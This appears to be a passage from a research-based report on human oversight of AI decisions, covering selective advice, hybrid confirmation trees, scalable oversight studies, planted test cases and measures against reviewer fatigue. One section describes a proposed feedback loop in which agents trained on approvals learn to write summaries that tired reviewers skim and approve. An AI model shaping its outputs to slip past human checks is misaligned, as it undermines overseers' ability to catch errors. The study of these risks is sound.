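Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2% accepted the advice after constant advising and 53.3% after selective advising. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the drop among people who felt less expert was not significant by itself. How well participants answered on their own did not change the effect, so it seems to depend on how expert people feel rather than how skilled they are.

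Withholding advice in some cases seems to have prevented a decline in how often people who considered themselves experts accepted corrections. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted the correction 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Those who received selective advice accepted it 60.6% of the time early on and 67.2% later.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental burden. Someone with a firm opinion has to weigh it against every recommendation, and may eventually stop doing so. Getting no advice on some cases spares them that work, but it doesn't relieve someone who feels lost, because they still have to make a difficult decision. People who felt expert reported less mental burden with selective advice (2.14 on a five-point scale) than without it (2.64), while the others reported 2.81 either way.

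In the researchers' model, lower burden raised acceptance among people who felt expert by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. Selective advice had almost no remaining effect in the model, but the researchers assumed this effect was the same for everyone, so an increase among people who felt expert and a decrease among the rest could have cancelled out. Participants also rated their burden after the last decision, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had responded to the advice.

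The experiment can't show whether selective advice improves discrimination, because every question had two good options and the AI always recommended one of them. Accepting more advice could only help or make no difference, so it isn't surprising that final answers improved among people who felt expert. Suppose their d' was 0.4, similar to the value in several other advice experiments, and selective advice only lowered their threshold. The same rise in acceptance of right advice would then come with a rise in acceptance of wrong advice from about 24% to 38%.

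An access team that wants experienced reviewers to keep reading recommendations could try withholding the least useful ones. To test this, the team would need to include some wrong recommendations and report results separately for reviewers who consider themselves experts and those who don't, because averaging the two groups could hide opposite effects.

### Two independent judgments and a tie-breaker

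The hybrid confirmation tree uses no advice. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides. At least one person has therefore supported every final decision.

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The person and the AI are both right with probability p·a. They disagree if the person is right and the AI wrong, with probability p(1 − a), or the other way round, with probability a(1 − p). The second person then picks the right answer with probability p, so

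accuracy = p·a + [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)]·p

If people are right 75% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 access requests would turn out as follows.

| First person | AI | Requests | Who settles it | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 675 | Nobody, the shared answer stands | 675 |
| Right | Wrong | 75 | Second person | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 225 | Second person | 169 |
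| Wrong | Wrong | 25 | Nobody, the shared answer stands | 0 |

The tree gets 900 requests right, compared with 750 for one person alone and 844 for a majority vote of three people. It needs a second person for 300 requests.

The AI alone would also get 900 right, because the tree overrules it only when both people disagree with it. Each person's answer has odds of 3 to 1 of being right, so two who agree independently have odds of 9 to 1, the same as the AI's. In general, the tree beats the AI alone only if a is below p² / [p² + (1 − p)²], where a is the AI's accuracy and p is each person's. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the tree would reach 88%. With one that is right 95% of the time, the tree would reach only 92%, making it less accurate than the AI alone.

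The same people would do worse with the AI as an advisor. They would be right 81% of the time if they responded to its advice as people did on average in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. When people in those datasets disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

Those datasets contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing judgments that people had made without AI in every possible way and calculating what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases. At those rates, a review of 84 permissions would need 18 to 41 second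 opinions.

The gain came from a much lower threshold for following the AI, with little sign of better discrimination between right and wrong advice. In disagreements, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong. Treating these as acceptance rates gives a discrimination score (d') of about 0.5 and a threshold (c) of about −0.3, compared with 0.4 and +0.6 for people who received advice. The lower threshold helped overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than people with advice.

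The exception is a task that people can't do. In the hotel-review dataset, people barely beat chance, so the tie-breaker's choice was nearly random. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70% there, well below the AI's 87%. The researchers also compared the tree with 16 displays that added explanations or other information. It did clearly better than 11, about as well as two, and worse than three, all from the hotel-review study. An access reviewer who can't tell what a permission allows is in a similar position, and asking a second reviewer who doesn't know either wouldn't help.

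Shared errors also limit the tree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out that when people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the tree can't beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people. In the example above, the first person shares 25 of the AI's 100 mistakes. If attackers write tickets that convince both, the first person might share 60, and all 60 would stand without a second person reviewing them. The overlap between people's mistakes and those of Anthropic's automated check suggests this is a realistic concern.

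A simpler rule would grant access only if both the person and the AI approve. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 requests are illegitimate, and the people and the AI are each as accurate on those as on legitimate ones. The tree would produce five wrong grants and 95 wrong refusals. The simpler rule would produce about one wrong grant and 309 wrong refusals, so it is worth using only if a wrong grant does more than 57 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. An organisation can also keep the tree and set the AI to refuse more readily, which sends more doubtful approvals to the second person.

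The most skilled people are the sensible choice to break ties. In five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, the weakest third of decision-makers were 17 percentage points more accurate in a tree with a highly skilled tie-breaker than with AI advice. When the tie-breaker came from the weakest third, people at every skill level did slightly worse in the tree than with advice. A manager could therefore make the first judgment on a permission, and the system's owner could settle disagreements.

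The tree doesn't work for an AI agent's own requests, because a request to run a command already counts as the agent's vote to approve it. A separate model would have to judge the command, preferably from different evidence.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person and an AI together can make more correct decisions than either would alone, even if nobody checks the AI's answers. Suppose a reviewer knows the right decision on 30 of 100 requests and guesses on the other 70, getting half of those right, for a total of 65. An AI is right on 70% of the requests in each group. If the reviewer decides the 30 familiar requests and copies the AI on the rest, they get 79 right.

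Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that this strategy helps explain a well-known result in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. This seemed to show that people could get good answers from an unreliable model by questioning it.

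Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. On a second test, about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference. People could rarely have known those answers already, so relying on their own knowledge instead of sending messages would not have helped them.

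The evidence is suggestive, but people probably ask more about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so careful questioning could produce the same pattern. The warning about the strategy holds either way. If the AI improves to 95% accuracy and the requests become so technical that the reviewer knows the answer to only two in 100, the reviewer raises the number of right decisions from 95 to 95.1, an excellent result with hardly any human check left.

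The researchers also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an old model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also saw arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

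The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

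People were right 73% of the time with the guidance and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people who each spent about 16 hours on research did no better than if they had copied every answer.

Doing research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Many participants took finding no contradiction as confirmation. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." The guidance contributed to this, because experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer when the model was wrong.

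Finding nothing that contradicts an AI's approval is good evidence that the approval is right only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose an approval has a 25% chance of being wrong. If a check exposes 80% of wrong approvals and never casts doubt on a right one, a clean result lowers the risk to about 6%. If the check exposes only 10% of wrong approvals, the risk is still about 23%. An operator who rereads a ticket and finds nothing suspicious is usually closer to the second case.

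The experiments used old models and unfamiliar topics, and access reviewers may know more about their colleagues' work than the freelancers did about surgery. But the experiments provide a useful standard for any oversight arrangement. The operator and the AI together should do better than the operator would by always deferring to the AI.

### Planting cases with known answers

Real threats are rare at airports, so airports measure screeners' attention with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. Screeners learn immediately that the image was a test, and in the United States those who fall below a monthly standard must take further training. Anthropic's experiment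 with dangerous commands used the same idea.

Planted cases may also help people find real threats. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only one display in ten contained one. In one block, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into the 250 ordinary ones and pointed out the T after each answer. The students then found more of the T's in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms, already very rare, did not increase. A later experiment suggested that the planted cases worked by making targets seem more common, not by giving feedback.

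The benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. When the same researchers had people look for both a T and an O but planted only one of the two letters, people got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. In a further experiment, four in five planted cases contained the same letter. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling that letter but didn't inspect more of the display. If an organisation always plants the permissions of employees who have left, its reviewers may become good at spotting those and still miss a current employee with far too much access.

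The evidence from actual baggage screening is weaker than its wide use suggests. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the reliability and validity of data from planted threats as poorly researched. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of the planted images look unrealistic, which could make them easier or harder to notice than a real weapon.

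A small number of planted errors also gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. With four planted errors in each quarterly review, it would take more than a year to reach 20. The results are more useful for a whole department. If 100 reviewers see four planted errors each, the organisation can estimate the average catch rate to within about five percentage points. It also needs to know how often those reviewers remove permissions that people need.

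### Proposals for organisations

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on people's approvals, tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to write summaries that are easy to skim. The paper presents no experiment of its own but collects many proposals for preventing this, and the evidence for them varies widely.

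| Proposal | Relevant evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Record the operator's view before showing advice | Agudo and colleagues found no significant improvement in final decisions | Tested in general studies, with mixed results |
| Plant known errors | People found more rare letters of the kind the researchers planted | Tested in visual search, unproven for access decisions |
| Assign reviewers with the right expertise | Skilled tie-breakers helped most in the data from Berger and colleagues | Indirect support |
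| Watch for falling review times | In the access review by Baumer and colleagues, only the very fastest participants stood out as worse | Weak support |
| Watch whether reviewers stop asking for more information | None, a new idea from Mitchell and colleagues | Untested |
| Check whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | None, a new idea from Mitchell and colleagues | Untested |
| Require breaks, rotate tasks and share long shifts | Research on attention and rules for flight crews | Untested for access decisions |
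| Keep approvers separate from those who benefit, and drop output targets | Argument only | Untested for access decisions |

Planted errors could make some of the other measures easier to interpret. If an operator disagrees with an AI less and less often, they may be getting tired or the AI may be getting better. If they also miss more of the planted errors, tiredness is the more likely explanation, and the organisation could give them a break or a different task. The right length of a shift is unclear even in baggage screening. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, but according to the thesis on baggage inspection, researchers know little about how performance changes over that period.

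Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. This use could also make the data less accurate, because a reviewer who knows that short review times look bad can leave each request open for an extra minute while doing something else.

Separating roles would matter most for permission prompts, because the programmer who supervises an agent usually wants the agent to finish. A colleague with no stake in the task would have less reason to approve a command without checking it carefully, but would also know less about the task and might rely more on the agent's explanation. An experiment could test which effect is larger by sending the same planted commands to both the programmer and the colleague.
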